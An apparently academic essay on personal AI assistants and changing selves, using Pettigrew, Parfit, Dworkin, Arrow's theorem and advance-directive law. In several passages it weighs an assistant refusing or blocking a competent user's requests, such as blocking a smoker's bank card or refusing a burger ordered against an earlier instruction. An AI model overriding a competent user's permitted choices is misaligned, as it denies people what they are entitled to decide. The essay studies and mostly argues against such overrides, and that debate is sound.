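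Fernando's pension shows how this could work. Suppose the numbers below measure how well each option fits his tastes at each time.

| Fernando's tastes | A tenth goes to charity | His children get it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 6 |
| In retirement | 2 | 9 |

If he gives his present tastes a weight of w and his later tastes the rest, charity scores 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w and his children score 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w. Charity scores higher when w is greater than 7/11, or about 64 per cent. He will therefore tell his assistant to decline the scheme if he weights the two equally, and to accept it if he gives his present tastes three-quarters of the weight. Under the present-self rule, the assistant does as he asks in both cases. An assistant using a weighted-average rule with the same weights would do the same, but the two rules differ in who chooses the weights.

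That is a good reason to leave the choice to Fernando, because there may be no correct answer for anyone else to apply. Burri points out that the only rational constraint Pettigrew's theory places on the weights is that they add up to one. Pettigrew does suggest giving more weight to selves psychologically closer to the present one. Burri objects with the case of Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. It seems at least reasonable to give Fernanda's retired self more weight, because its values are morally better. A designer who settles this question for every user substitutes their own opinion for the users' opinions.

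An assistant that adds its own weighting may also count the later selves twice. Suppose Fernando has already thought about his retirement and given his later tastes a quarter of the weight. His considered scores are 8 for charity and 6.75 for his children. If the assistant treats these as his present self's utilities and averages them equally with his retired self's, charity gets (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and his children get (6.75 + 9)/2 = 7.875, so the assistant declines the scheme. It has raised the later self's share from a quarter to five-eighths, and Fernando's present tastes count for less than they would have if he had not already considered his later ones.

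None of this guarantees that the present self will be considerate. Under the present-self rule, an assistant will spend the rent money for a user who cares about nothing beyond the weekend, as readily as it obeys Fernando. The present self is a dictator under this rule even when it is considerate. Defenders of the rule can reply that an assistant often can't tell a careless instruction from a considered one. Someone who empties her savings to travel may be acting on impulse or may have planned the trip for years. But the assistant can usually ask her, and sometimes she will admit that she hasn't thought about later. The reply is therefore only a reason for the assistant to be slow to assume carelessness.

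### The tyranny of the current self

The present-self rule doesn't stop values from changing, although Pettigrew calls it tyrannical because it lets people give up their values only when doing so serves those values. Blandine stopped wanting to be a musician without deciding to. Under the rule, her assistant would have looked for bands one year and physics courses the next. Giang, who wishes he valued frivolity more, could ask his assistant for help with that. The rule only prevents an assistant from changing a user's values when she doesn't want it to.

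Aneri isn't trapped either, since she can weigh her future values herself before she instructs her assistant. Pettigrew's criticism applies to someone who refuses to consider any values except her present ones. He may be right that such a person chooses badly, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should choose for her, and his own adoption case suggests that it shouldn't. His theory is about how a person should weigh her selves when she decides, and she can accept all of it while denying that anyone else may weigh them against her will.

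Following the present self can lead to a subtler kind of tyranny, which is harder to dismiss. An assistant that chooses a user's news, music and company to suit her current tastes will show her fewer of the things that might change them. If Blandine's assistant had filled every evening with rehearsals, she might never have picked up a book on physics, even though each evening would have been what she wanted that day. She could have asked for something unfamiliar, but people rarely ask for things they don't know they are missing. A designer can reduce this problem without a new deference rule by having the assistant mention unfamiliar options and let the user choose.

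The present self may also try to obstruct later selves. Thomas Nagel objected that if people's reasons depend on their present desires, they can have reason to lay traps for their future selves. A young radical who dreads becoming respectable could have his assistant put his name to every petition it can find, so that no respectable employer will ever want him. Parfit gives the same answer as he does for intertemporal dilemmas. That answer may be enough to defend a theory of rationality, but it is less reassuring about an assistant that would help the man lay these traps and then help him escape them over the next thirty years.

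### The young smoker

Parfit's young smoker is a boy, so one could attribute his lack of concern to immaturity and exempt him from the rule. An adult who knows the same risks and cares as little about them is a better test. Since he already knows the risks, his assistant can't help him by giving him information. He could give his later self weight in his own ordering, but he chooses not to.

Parfit argues that one reason to care about our own futures is that we are psychologically connected to our later selves, through memory, intention and character, for example. These connections weaken over the decades, so the smoker needn't be irrational to care less about a later self who is only faintly connected to him. Parfit therefore objects to great imprudence on moral grounds. The smoker increases the total amount of suffering, even if the suffering is his own. Or he may have special obligations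 to his future self, like those people have to their parents, pupils or clients. Future selves, like future generations, "have no vote" and can't defend themselves.

This strengthens the case for interfering, because people generally deny that we may stop others from acting irrationally but accept that we may stop serious wrongdoing. Parfit therefore holds that autonomy doesn't include a right to do yourself great harm for no good reason, and that we should prevent such harm even if this requires coercion. He still accepts two familiar objections to interfering, that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to recognise those mistakes.

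The words "for no good reason" matter because Parfit also imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows this would be worse for him and would cut off many good years, but he thinks the choice is rational. An assistant that refused to help whenever its user would suffer for it would refuse both him and the smoker. To tell the two apart, it has to consider what the person gains or achieves by accepting the harm, which their ordering alone doesn't show.

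The smoker's assistant could order his cigarettes, decline to order them, or stop him from buying any, perhaps by blocking his bank card. If smoking seriously wrongs his later self, ordering the cigarettes makes the assistant an accomplice. If it declines, he can still walk to the shop. Blocking his card overrides a competent person's refusal to let it interfere, so it needs a much stronger justification. Parfit's argument might provide one in extreme cases, but the two objections he raises himself are especially strong against an assistant that controls someone's money. The difference between declining and blocking also shrinks as people depend more on their assistants. If the smoker can buy nothing without his assistant, declining to order cigarettes comes close to stopping him from buying them.

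### Authority over instructions without authority over the user's good

A defender of the present self could mean that the assistant should do what the present self asks, or that whatever the present self prefers is good for the user. The second claim fails in both of Parfit's cases. The smoker and the man who dies to save others both know that they are probably doing something worse for themselves. If their present preferences settled what was good for them, they would both be wrong about that. The second man's choice is also admirable precisely because it is bad for him, so even a person with every right to decide may not be choosing what is best for himself.

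The claim about instructions is easier to defend, though it has to be weaker than the present-self rule. When a competent user refuses to let her assistant do something to her or on her behalf, the argument from consent supports obeying her, whatever she will think later. When she asks it to do something, it should normally comply, because she knows more than it does about what she wants and there may be no better judge of how much her later selves should count. It may decline to help her inflict grave harm on a later self for no good reason. This exception means the present self isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, although it will get its way in nearly every ordinary decision. If a user is sick of dieting, her assistant doesn't put her on a diet today, but it tells her it predicts that in a few months she will wish she had eaten in moderation.

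## When an earlier instruction conflicts with a present one

Suppose a user tells her assistant on Sunday to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. On Thursday evening she asks it to order a burger. If it refuses, her Sunday self decides what her Thursday self eats, as under the initial-self rule. If it orders the burger, it follows the present-self rule, but this makes her Sunday instruction useless, because she meant it for times when she would want unhealthy food.

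The present-self rule still allows some kinds of self-binding. On Sunday the assistant could close the user's accounts with delivery companies, because that is what she wants on Sunday. But it can't promise to refuse her on Thursday and then keep the promise. Closing the accounts is cruder, because it also stops her from sending dinner to a sick friend. An assistant that could keep its promise would be able to refuse dinner orders for her and still send one to the friend.

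A user who wants help with self-control therefore has a reason to prefer an assistant that doesn't always obey her. But if she can release it from its promise whenever she likes, the promise won't help her much.

### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise not to agree, even if he later wants her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

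Parfit compares this with making a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. Begging doesn't seem to release your friend, and Parfit thinks this is because addiction clouds your judgment. Extreme stress, pain or temptation can have the same effect. Most of us believe that people whose judgment isn't clouded can always release others from promises made to them.

The wife therefore needs some other reason to refuse. She might take her husband's change of mind as proof that he can no longer make considered judgments. Or she might think she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the cynical man now asking her to break it is only his later self. In that case nobody can release her, just as nobody could release her from a promise to help a man's children once he had died.

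Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also thinks people can't bind others by their promises. If the middle-aged man counts as someone else, the young man had no right to give away land that this other person would inherit. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, so her promise may bind her less. And the husband still has many of his old memories, traits and projects, so he may keep some of his right to release her.

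Parfit could reply that the only promise in the story is the wife's, and that it binds only her. But if she keeps it, the middle-aged man loses his estates, and her only justification is the wish of someone who, on this view, is a different person.

Between Sunday and Thursday the user keeps almost all of her memories, plans and character. She is still the person who gave the instruction, so the idea of a replaced self can't justify refusing her the burger. If the assistant may refuse her, it must be because her craving clouds her judgment or because competent people can give up the power to release others from a promise. Parfit says most of us reject the second claim.

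### Dworkin on changing one's mind

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks why we should respect decisions that seem bad for the person making them. He favors the view that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. On the view he favors, a competent person can also decide how others should treat her once she is no longer competent, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

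He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one out of weakness. When the Witness needs blood to survive, he pleads for it.

| His state when he pleads | What he is expected to think later | Dworkin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, but finds that he wants to live | He will be appalled tomorrow | Give the transfusion |
| Temporarily deranged | He will be appalled when he recovers | Withhold it |

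The document and the expected regret are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why Dworkin treats the cases differently. The difference is whether the man can change his mind in the sense that autonomy protects. If he can, his new decision replaces the old one.

Dworkin and Parfit might therefore disagree about the burger. Dworkin uses "competence" to mean a general ability to see particular decisions as part of a life organised around one's convictions. A hungry person still has that ability, so on Dworkin's view the assistant should order the burger. Parfit's condition is easier to meet. It requires only that something clouds the person's judgment, which a strong enough craving might do. A designer who says only that the assistant may overrule an "impaired" user hasn't yet chosen between these two standards.

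### Margo

In his later book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin discusses Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease but enjoys her life. He imagines that before she became ill, she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment.

Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow the directive, partly for her own good. He distinguishes experiential interests from critical ones, as Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. Someone who casually enjoys golf has an experiential interest in playing it, and people who don't enjoy golf aren't missing anything they ought to want. Critical interests matter more, because people's lives go worse when these interests aren't met. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin thinks it would be cruel to make Margo live through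 a period that conflicted with her critical interests, even if she had forgotten them.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should disregard the earlier wishes of patients with incurable dementia who are enjoying their lives. She argued that nobody who writes a directive like Margo's has lived with dementia, and Dworkin himself acknowledges that people aren't the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. She also objected on moral grounds that the patient in front of the doctor would lose a life she has no complaint about.

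Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, questions whether Margo's present self has only experiences to lose. She disputes Dworkin's claims that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. A woman who no longer knows what year it is might still believe that she mustn't lie to her daughter, and think less of herself if she did. If so, she still has convictions, and Dworkin's reasons for respecting Margo's earlier convictions also apply to this woman's present ones. *Advance decisions in dementia* claims more modestly that patients keep some right to autonomy in the present because it gives them a sense of liberty.

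In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) says that dementia can make a person's beliefs about the consequences of a choice less reliable, but he doubts that it makes her values less legitimate. He thinks carers should help her find the best way to get what she wants, and be very slow to impose other values on her. For example, he asks why a vegetarian's living will should stop her from eating meat if she asks for it after developing dementia. Her earlier selves may have some claim over who inherits their savings, because they made sacrifices to build them up, but he finds it harder to see why their years without meat should oblige her to remain vegetarian.

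Like Pettigrew's carers, the assistant can remind the user of something she has forgotten, such as a blood test in the morning. If she still wants the burger, the conflict is between what she valued on Sunday and what she values now.

### Advance refusals in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets an adult with capacity refuse a specified treatment in advance, in case it is proposed when she lacks the capacity to consent to it. If this "advance decision" is valid and applies to the treatment, it has the same effect as if she had capacity and refused the treatment at the time. Sections 24 to 26 limit this power.

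- She can withdraw or alter the decision at any time when she has capacity to do so, and she doesn't have to withdraw it in writing.
- The decision doesn't apply while she has capacity to give or refuse consent to the treatment.
- It stops being valid if she later gives someone a lasting power of attorney over the same treatment, or does anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision".
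- It doesn't apply if the treatment isn't the one she specified or if any circumstances she specified are absent. Nor does it apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that she failed to anticipate circumstances that would have affected her decision.
- If she wants to refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must do so in writing and state that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk. She, or someone she directs, must sign the document, and a witness must sign it too.

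An advance decision therefore never binds a competent patient. If the assistant followed the same principle, it would order the burger unless the user lacked capacity.

She also can't use the document to make doctors ignore signs that she has changed her mind. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) discusses a woman whose document included a clause that behaviour seemingly contrary to it shouldn't count as a change of decision. The judge indicated that he would have found this clause invalid. The user's Sunday instruction to refuse her later requests has much the same purpose.

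The Act doesn't specify whether something a patient does after losing capacity can undo her decision. Ruck Keene observes that if it couldn't, her decision might oblige doctors to withhold treatment even while she begged for it. In a 2021 case, *Re PW*, the court held that a patient's words or actions, before or after she loses capacity, can undo the decision if they are clearly inconsistent with its remaining her fixed decision. In an earlier case, another judge thought that contrary views expressed only fleetingly wouldn't be enough. A patient who can no longer formally withdraw her decision may therefore still be able to undo it, especially if she opposes it steadily.

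### The Dutch judgment

The English Act covers only refusals. Dutch law also allows people to request euthanasia in writing, in case they later become unable to express their will. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) ruled on when a doctor may follow such a request from a patient with advanced dementia.

In Pans's (2022) summary of the facts, the patient was a 74-year-old woman who had written requests in 2012 and 2015. She had recently moved to a nursing home, where she was confused, angry and frightened, cried a lot and wandered at night. Her wish to die came and went, and she could no longer express it properly. Her doctor hadn't discussed it with her and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. When the doctor gave her the injection, she sat up, either resisting or startled.

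The court held that a written request must specifically ask for euthanasia if advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing her will. Doctors may interpret its wording in light of other evidence of what she intended. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and there is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one. Even then, the patient's behaviour or words may rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition differs from the one she described in her request. The court upheld the lower court's finding that the doctor had acted with due care, so the doctor was not criminally liable.

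The judgment gives the earlier self less authority than this outcome may suggest. The request permits a doctor to act only if the patient is suffering unbearably at the time, and it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. If Margo had asked for euthanasia instead of refusing treatment, a doctor could not have granted her request because she was content.

The case also shows how hard it is to write instructions for a future state. In 2012 the woman asked for euthanasia to be carried out when she could no longer be at home with her husband but was still competent to some extent. By the time she moved to the nursing home, she could hardly express the wish. Someone had to decide whether her request applied to her new situation, even though it didn't quite describe it.

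### What people with bipolar disorder want

People with dementia usually can't say later whether following their directive was right. Severe episodes of bipolar disorder, however, do end, and people often have several. Some people therefore write self-binding directives, in which they agree in advance to admission or treatment even if they refuse it during a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a member of the treatment team also signs the directive, and that the person can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The Netherlands has explicit legislation on these directives.

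*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey of 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of the condition. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to its mailing list in 2017. The survey explained that a "self-binding statement" asks others to respect a person's advance care plan even if that person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness, and asked whether this was a good idea.

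| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably yes | 719 | 77 per cent |
| Neither yes nor no | 120 | 13 per cent |
| Probably or definitely no | 90 | 10 per cent |
| No answer | 3 | Less than 1 per cent |

The researchers also analysed written explanations from 565 of these people, most of whom had been in hospital for their mental health. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking. One agreed to be detained by staff if necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 thought their judgment could still be valid when they were unwell, and 33 had practical worries, such as that a plan might be out of date.

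These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only about 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and they may have been unusually interested in advance planning. The question also began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea. But many respondents knew from experience what they were agreeing to, which Margo couldn't have known.

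The survey offers less support for binding people who are still competent. The question didn't mention capacity, but Gergel and colleagues found that in most explanations, respondents seemed to assume the person would have lost it. Few of them had in mind someone like a user who wants her assistant to hold her to a diet while she is competent.

### Capacity and the list of voters

A designer could have the assistant obey the user's most recent competent self. If the user is competent on Thursday, that is her present self, so she gets her burger. If she is too drunk or ill to decide, the assistant follows the instruction she left when she was last competent.

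The exception for lack of capacity changes who counts as a voter. When the user lacks capacity on Thursday, her Thursday self isn't in the profile, so overruling it doesn't show that the rule has no dictator. Among the selves that do count, the most recent one gets its way in every possible profile, so the rule violates non-dictatorship whether or not the exception applies.

The result is different if the assistant refuses a competent user because of what she said on Sunday. Her Thursday self is then in the profile and doesn't get the burger it strictly prefers, so the present self isn't a dictator. However, if Sunday's instruction prevails whatever her later selves want, the designer has only put the Sunday self in charge of her meals.

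The assistant can't draw this distinction if it treats the request itself as evidence of incapacity. The Russian's wife could make this mistake by taking his change of mind as proof that he was no longer thinking properly. An assistant that did the same would count the present self only when it agreed with the earlier one. Ruck Keene warns against letting the urge to protect someone set the standard for capacity too high, and points out that competent patients can refuse treatment for fundamentally unwise reasons. The assistant should look for signs of incapacity other than the request for a burger, such as the user being confused about where she is.

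The earlier self may also have been the one who lacked capacity. In a case that Ruck Keene discusses, a 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia had signed a document that would have prevented doctors from force-feeding her. The judge held that a court shouldn't uphold a refusal of life-sustaining treatment if there is only doubtful evidence that the person had capacity when making it. An instruction to refuse all requests for fattening food could come from someone with the same illness, so the assistant shouldn't assume that the stricter self is the healthier one.

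### Foresight, delay and reversibility

When the user sets up the restriction, the assistant can ask which situations it should cover. She may have foreseen a craving after a bad day at work but not her sister's wedding or a doctor's advice to gain weight. The English Act makes an exception for unanticipated circumstances, and an assistant could do the same. But if a mere change in what she wants counts as unanticipated, the exception will cover every case in which the restriction matters. Ruck Keene has a similar worry about the argument that a patient wouldn't have made her decision if she had known how she would feel after losing capacity. He thinks that argument comes dangerously close to replacing her autonomy with paternalism.

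The designer could also let a competent user cancel the restriction, but only after a delay. If she asks for a burger on Thursday, for example, the assistant could refuse, then order one on Friday if she asks again. The delay should be long enough for most cravings to pass. If half of the remaining cravings pass every two hours, fewer than 2 per cent are left after twelve. A settled change of mind will usually outlast the delay, although the user has to put up with a refusal in the meantime.

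With a delay, whether the assistant orders a burger on Friday depends on three selves. The Sunday self is against it, so the assistant orders it only if the Thursday and Friday selves both want it. In this case, the delay gives the same result as a majority vote, and no single self can always get its way.

| Rule | Competent user asks for a burger | User without capacity asks | Whose preference about the food always prevails |
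|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every new request | Order it | Order it | The present self's |
| Obey the most recent competent self | Order it | Refuse | The most recent competent self's |
| Never lift the restriction | Refuse | Refuse | The Sunday self's |
| Lift it after a delay | Refuse at first, then order it if she asks again | Refuse | No one's |

A delay temporarily overrides a competent person, so it needs her clear agreement beforehand. It is easiest to justify when the assistant only declines to do something, because consent protects a person's right to refuse something more strongly than any right to demand it. If she had told the assistant to lock her front door whenever she craved a burger, it should unlock the door as soon as she asked, because she would be refusing to be confined.

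The delay should also depend on how much harm waiting could do. A day without a burger matters little, but a day without access to her savings could mean she loses a flat. When it isn't clear whether an earlier instruction still applies, the assistant should usually choose the action that is easier to undo. English law similarly allows doctors to provide life-sustaining treatment while a court considers a disputed advance decision. But what counts as easy to undo depends partly on the person's values. Most patients who receive an unwanted transfusion can still refuse the next one, but Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness would think that something worse than death had already happened to him.

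## What a rule without a dictator costs

Making a user wait before lifting a restriction stops any one self from always getting its way, but it settles only yes-or-no questions. When the assistant has three or more options to rank, Arrow's theorem applies, and a rule with no dictator must break at least one of his other four conditions. Majority voting on each pair can produce a cycle instead of an ordering. Borda scoring always gives an ordering but breaks independence, so the assistant's choice between two options can depend on how the selves rank a third.

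### How a third option changes the result

In the diet example, the moderate diet beat the strict one by 7 points to 6. The earlier self ranked the diets strict, moderate, none. Suppose it still likes the strict diet best but moves "none" above "moderate". The table adds up the points from the earlier, present and later selves, in that order.

| Option | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
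| Strict | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Moderate | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| None | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |

All three options now tie, though no self has changed how it ranks strict against moderate. The assistant was going to plan moderate meals, but now it needs a way to break the tie.

This matters more for an assistant than for an election, because the assistant usually writes the list of options. Suppose it adds two slightly worse versions of the strict diet, and every self ranks them directly below the original. With five options, points run from 5 to 1. The strict diet gets 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 points and the moderate diet gets 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, so adding two options that every self considers worse than the strict diet has made the strict diet the new winner. A designer could have the assistant merge nearly identical options, but would then have to decide how similar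 two options must be to count as one.

Pettigrew accepts the loss of independence because he thinks that where someone ranks the other options gives information about how strongly she prefers one career to another. Someone who ranks police officer first and librarian last out of five careers probably prefers police work by more than someone who ranks librarian second. In his five-career example, the current self ranked librarian second, and librarian beat police officer by 4.5 points to 4.25. He compares this with a second person whose selves rank those two careers in the same order as the first person's, but whose current self puts librarian last. Independence requires the same decision for both people, but police officer wins by 3.5 to 2.25 for the second person.

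The number of options ranked between two others is only a rough guide to how strongly someone prefers one to the other. Pettigrew uses two groups of three voters to show what orderings leave out.

| Group and option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, option a | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First group, option b | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second group, option a | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
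| Second group, option b | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, voters 1 and 3 prefer a and voter 2 prefers b. A rule that uses only orderings has to give both groups the same answer. Averages favour a in the first group and b in the second, where voter 2 cares much more than the others. He concludes that if we know how strongly people prefer their options, we should use that information.

### The weighted-average rule

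The weighted-average rule gives each self a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. If self i has weight wᵢ and assigns option x a utility of uᵢ(x), the option's score is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

The assistant chooses the option with the highest score. When it doesn't know how an option will turn out, Pettigrew has it average the selves' utilities for each possible outcome and use only the present self's probabilities. He reasons that all the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the present self acts on its best estimate after considering what the others believe. The other selves could complain if the present self used only its own utilities.

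If the designer fixes the weights in advance, an option's score depends only on how much the selves value that option. Adding worse versions of the strict diet would not change the scores of the strict and moderate diets. The rule still fails Arrow's independence condition, because the two groups of voters rank a and b identically and get different results. It keeps what Pettigrew calls the spirit of the condition, if not the letter. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such a rule, since it covers only rules whose input is a list of orderings.

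Pettigrew gives a geometrical argument for averaging numbers rather than combining them in another way, such as taking the median. He imagines three people whose utilities for going to the cinema and playing darts are (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). Plotted on a graph, these pairs are the corners of a triangle. The pair (6, 1) would be a poor compromise, because (6, 4) is closer to all three corners. For any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three corners. This isn't true of the points inside the triangle or on its edge, which are exactly the weighted averages of the three pairs.

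The argument assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure of how much two people's utilities differ, and this assumption rests on five further conditions. The argument also doesn't favour any particular weights, so it doesn't rule out a dictator, because each corner of the triangle is also a weighted average, with all the weight on one person.

Averaging can also override a unanimous preference. In the adoption case, every self preferred being a parent, but averaging overrode this because the choice changed how much the person would value either life. Differences in belief can have the same effect. Pettigrew describes Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75 per cent sure that it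 is the one she would like, so each values going at ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−5) = 1. Both prefer this to staying at home, which they value at 0. But the average of their utilities is −1 for either film, so the rule favours staying at home.

He is willing to override agreement like this, which he considers superficial because people have reached it for very different reasons. But if the outcome is described simply as "seeing *Washington*", each woman values it at 1, the average is 1, and under the rule they go to the cinema. The answer therefore depends on how detailed the description is. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves will ever care about. That is a lot to ask of an assistant, which would have to know what its user will care about in thirty years before it could set up the calculation.

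### Measuring two selves on one scale

Averaging also requires every self's utilities to be on the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

We can measure a single self's utilities fairly easily in principle. We set its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 100. To measure an outcome in between, we look for a gamble between the best and the worst that the self likes just as much. If it likes a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst as much as becoming a librarian for certain, becoming a librarian has a utility of 60. But 0 and 100 are arbitrary, so we still don't know whether one self's 60 is worth as much as another's.

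Pettigrew objects to the seemingly natural assumption that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more and more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and takes the value 0, which raises the utility of everything else, including lemon ice cream, even though he doesn't value lemon ice cream any more than before.

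The economist John Harsanyi suggested asking one person to imagine being each of the others, and to judge whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another. Someone deciding whether to become a parent would have to imagine being a future self whose values parenthood has changed, and make the same kind of judgment. L. A. Paul thinks we can't do this, and Pettigrew isn't sure he could.

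Pettigrew's own proposal asks people to compare differences in value. After Aneri joins the police, she might judge that the value she places on her life as a police officer has risen by as much as she used to think a change of ice cream would add to it. Two judgments of this kind are enough to put both selves' utilities on one scale, and Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people for them. But the best judge is someone who has held both sets of values, and Aneri has to choose before she has held the second. Her assistant could ask people who have already joined the police, but it would need to know whether their utilities are on the same scale as hers.

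### Aneri's choice in numbers

Suppose Aneri and her assistant have solved this problem. Working in conservation wouldn't change her values, so it is worth 7 to both her present self and her later self. Police work is worth 3 to her present self and 8 to the later self it would produce. These numbers fit Pettigrew's description, in which police work would suit her later values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

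If her present self has a weight of w and her later self has the rest, conservation scores 7 whatever w is. Police work scores

3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w.

Police work scores higher than conservation's 7 only if w, the weight on Aneri's present self, is below one fifth. She should therefore join the police only if her later self counts more than four times as much as her present one. With equal weights, police work scores 5.5, so she should choose conservation.

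Small errors in matching the scales can change this answer completely. Adding 2 to every utility of the police self doesn't change what that self prefers or which gambles it would accept, so both sets of numbers describe it equally well. But the addition changes how the police self compares with the others, as the table shows. The last row uses the utilities Pettigrew chose for his illustration, in which conservation is worth 5 throughout and police work is worth 3 now and 10 later.

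| Utilities | Score for police work | Score for conservation | Present weight below which police work wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8 − 5w | 7 | 20 per cent |
| Police self's utilities raised by 2 | 10 − 7w | 7 | 43 per cent |
| Police self's utilities lowered by 2 | 6 − 3w | 7 | Police work never wins |
| Pettigrew's numbers | 10 − 7w | 5 | 71 per cent |

### Who sets the weights, and how

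Neither Arrow's conditions nor the argument for averaging determines what w should be. A rule can give the present self 99 per cent of the weight and still have no dictator. So people who disagree about whether Aneri should follow her present self or her later one can accept the weighted-average rule and keep disagreeing about w.

Pettigrew thinks some weights are more reasonable than others, for two main reasons. One is connection, the idea that a self should get more weight if it shares more of your memories, beliefs and values. This favours conservation, because police work wins only if Aneri's later self gets more than four-fifths of the weight, and ten years in the police would make that self less like her present one.

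A designer could instead give equal weight to every year of Aneri's life from now on. If this year counts as one self and she would spend n years in the police, her present self has a weight of 1/(n + 1). This is below one fifth if she stays for more than four years, so for any normal career an assistant following the rule would recommend joining. Both methods sound reasonable, but they lead to different jobs.

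Weights based on shared values also have the same problem as Borda scoring. Suppose Aneri's police self comes to care less about music, which has nothing to do with either job. If that makes her police self less similar to her present self, it gets less weight, which could shift the decision towards conservation. Pettigrew acknowledges that averages satisfy their version of independence only if the weights don't depend on what the selves think of other options.

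Pettigrew's second reason concerns sacrifices, and it can justify giving weight to past selves. He disagrees here with the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to decide partly based on what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own hobbies to teach her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is almost undecided about going, and it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine's earlier selves likewise gave up time with friends to practise music and study, and without that work she wouldn't have her university place. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their love of music some weight.

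Pettigrew rejects a more familiar argument for counting past selves. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Many people think he shouldn't, and one could explain this by giving weight to his past atheist values. Pettigrew thinks Bill is still an atheist and is tempted to act against his present values, so his past ones aren't needed to explain why he shouldn't call the priest. An assistant would find it hard to apply this distinction, because Bill would make the same request whether he was tempted or had converted.

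Burri doubts that the theory offers much practical guidance. She points out in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* that countless considerations affect which weights are reasonable, and that these can interact. She thinks the averaging rule is more useful for checking a decision than for making one. If no weights would justify what someone decided, it is worth asking why. If police work were worth 3 to Aneri now and 6 later, for example, no weights could justify choosing it over conservation at 7. With the original numbers, some weights justify police work and others justify conservation.

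Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more guidance. That may reassure a person who is prepared to use her judgment, but a designer who wants software to apply the rule has to choose a value for w or ask each user for one.

### Selves that differ in patience

Some drawbacks of having no dictator appear only when the assistant plans over time. People often value rewards less the longer they have to wait for them. Economists usually model this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each period of delay. Someone with a daily discount factor of 0.8 values 10 units of utility tomorrow as much as 8 today.

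*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who decide by adding their utilities. His discount factor is 0.5 and hers is 0.8. They can have 10 units each on one day or 15 each on the next.

| Choice | Total value of taking 10 | Total value of waiting for 15 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 | Take 10 |
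| Tomorrow or the day after | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 | Wait for 15 |

Today Constantine and Patience plan to pass up tomorrow's 10 and wait for the 15 a day later. When tomorrow comes, they face the choice in the first row and take the 10. Neither would do this alone, because Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait for the 15.

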